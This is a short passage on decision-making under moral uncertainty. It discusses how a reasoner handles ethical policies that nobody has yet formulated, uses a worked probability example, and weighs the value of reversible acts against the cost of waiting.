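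Policies that nobody has formulated are harder to include, because the catch-all that represents them has no verdicts, and so no stakes to multiply by its probability. Leaving it out has the same effect as assuming that it is neutral between X and Y. In one of the agent's earlier calculations, the catch-all ended with a probability of 0.29, W with 0.17 and D with 0.46. Counting only the known policies, X comes out ahead of Y by about 0.8. The unformulated policies would reverse this if, on average, they made X worse than Y by more than about 2.8, and she can't tell whether they do.

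She can still prefer acts that leave her free to change course. She can't take back a broken promise, for example. If she can do X next month as easily as today, waiting gives her time to hear of a policy she has missed. But waiting isn't always safe. If something she does every day is wrong under a policy nobody has formulated, each day she waits adds to the wrong, and she can't estimate how much until somebody formulates the policy.
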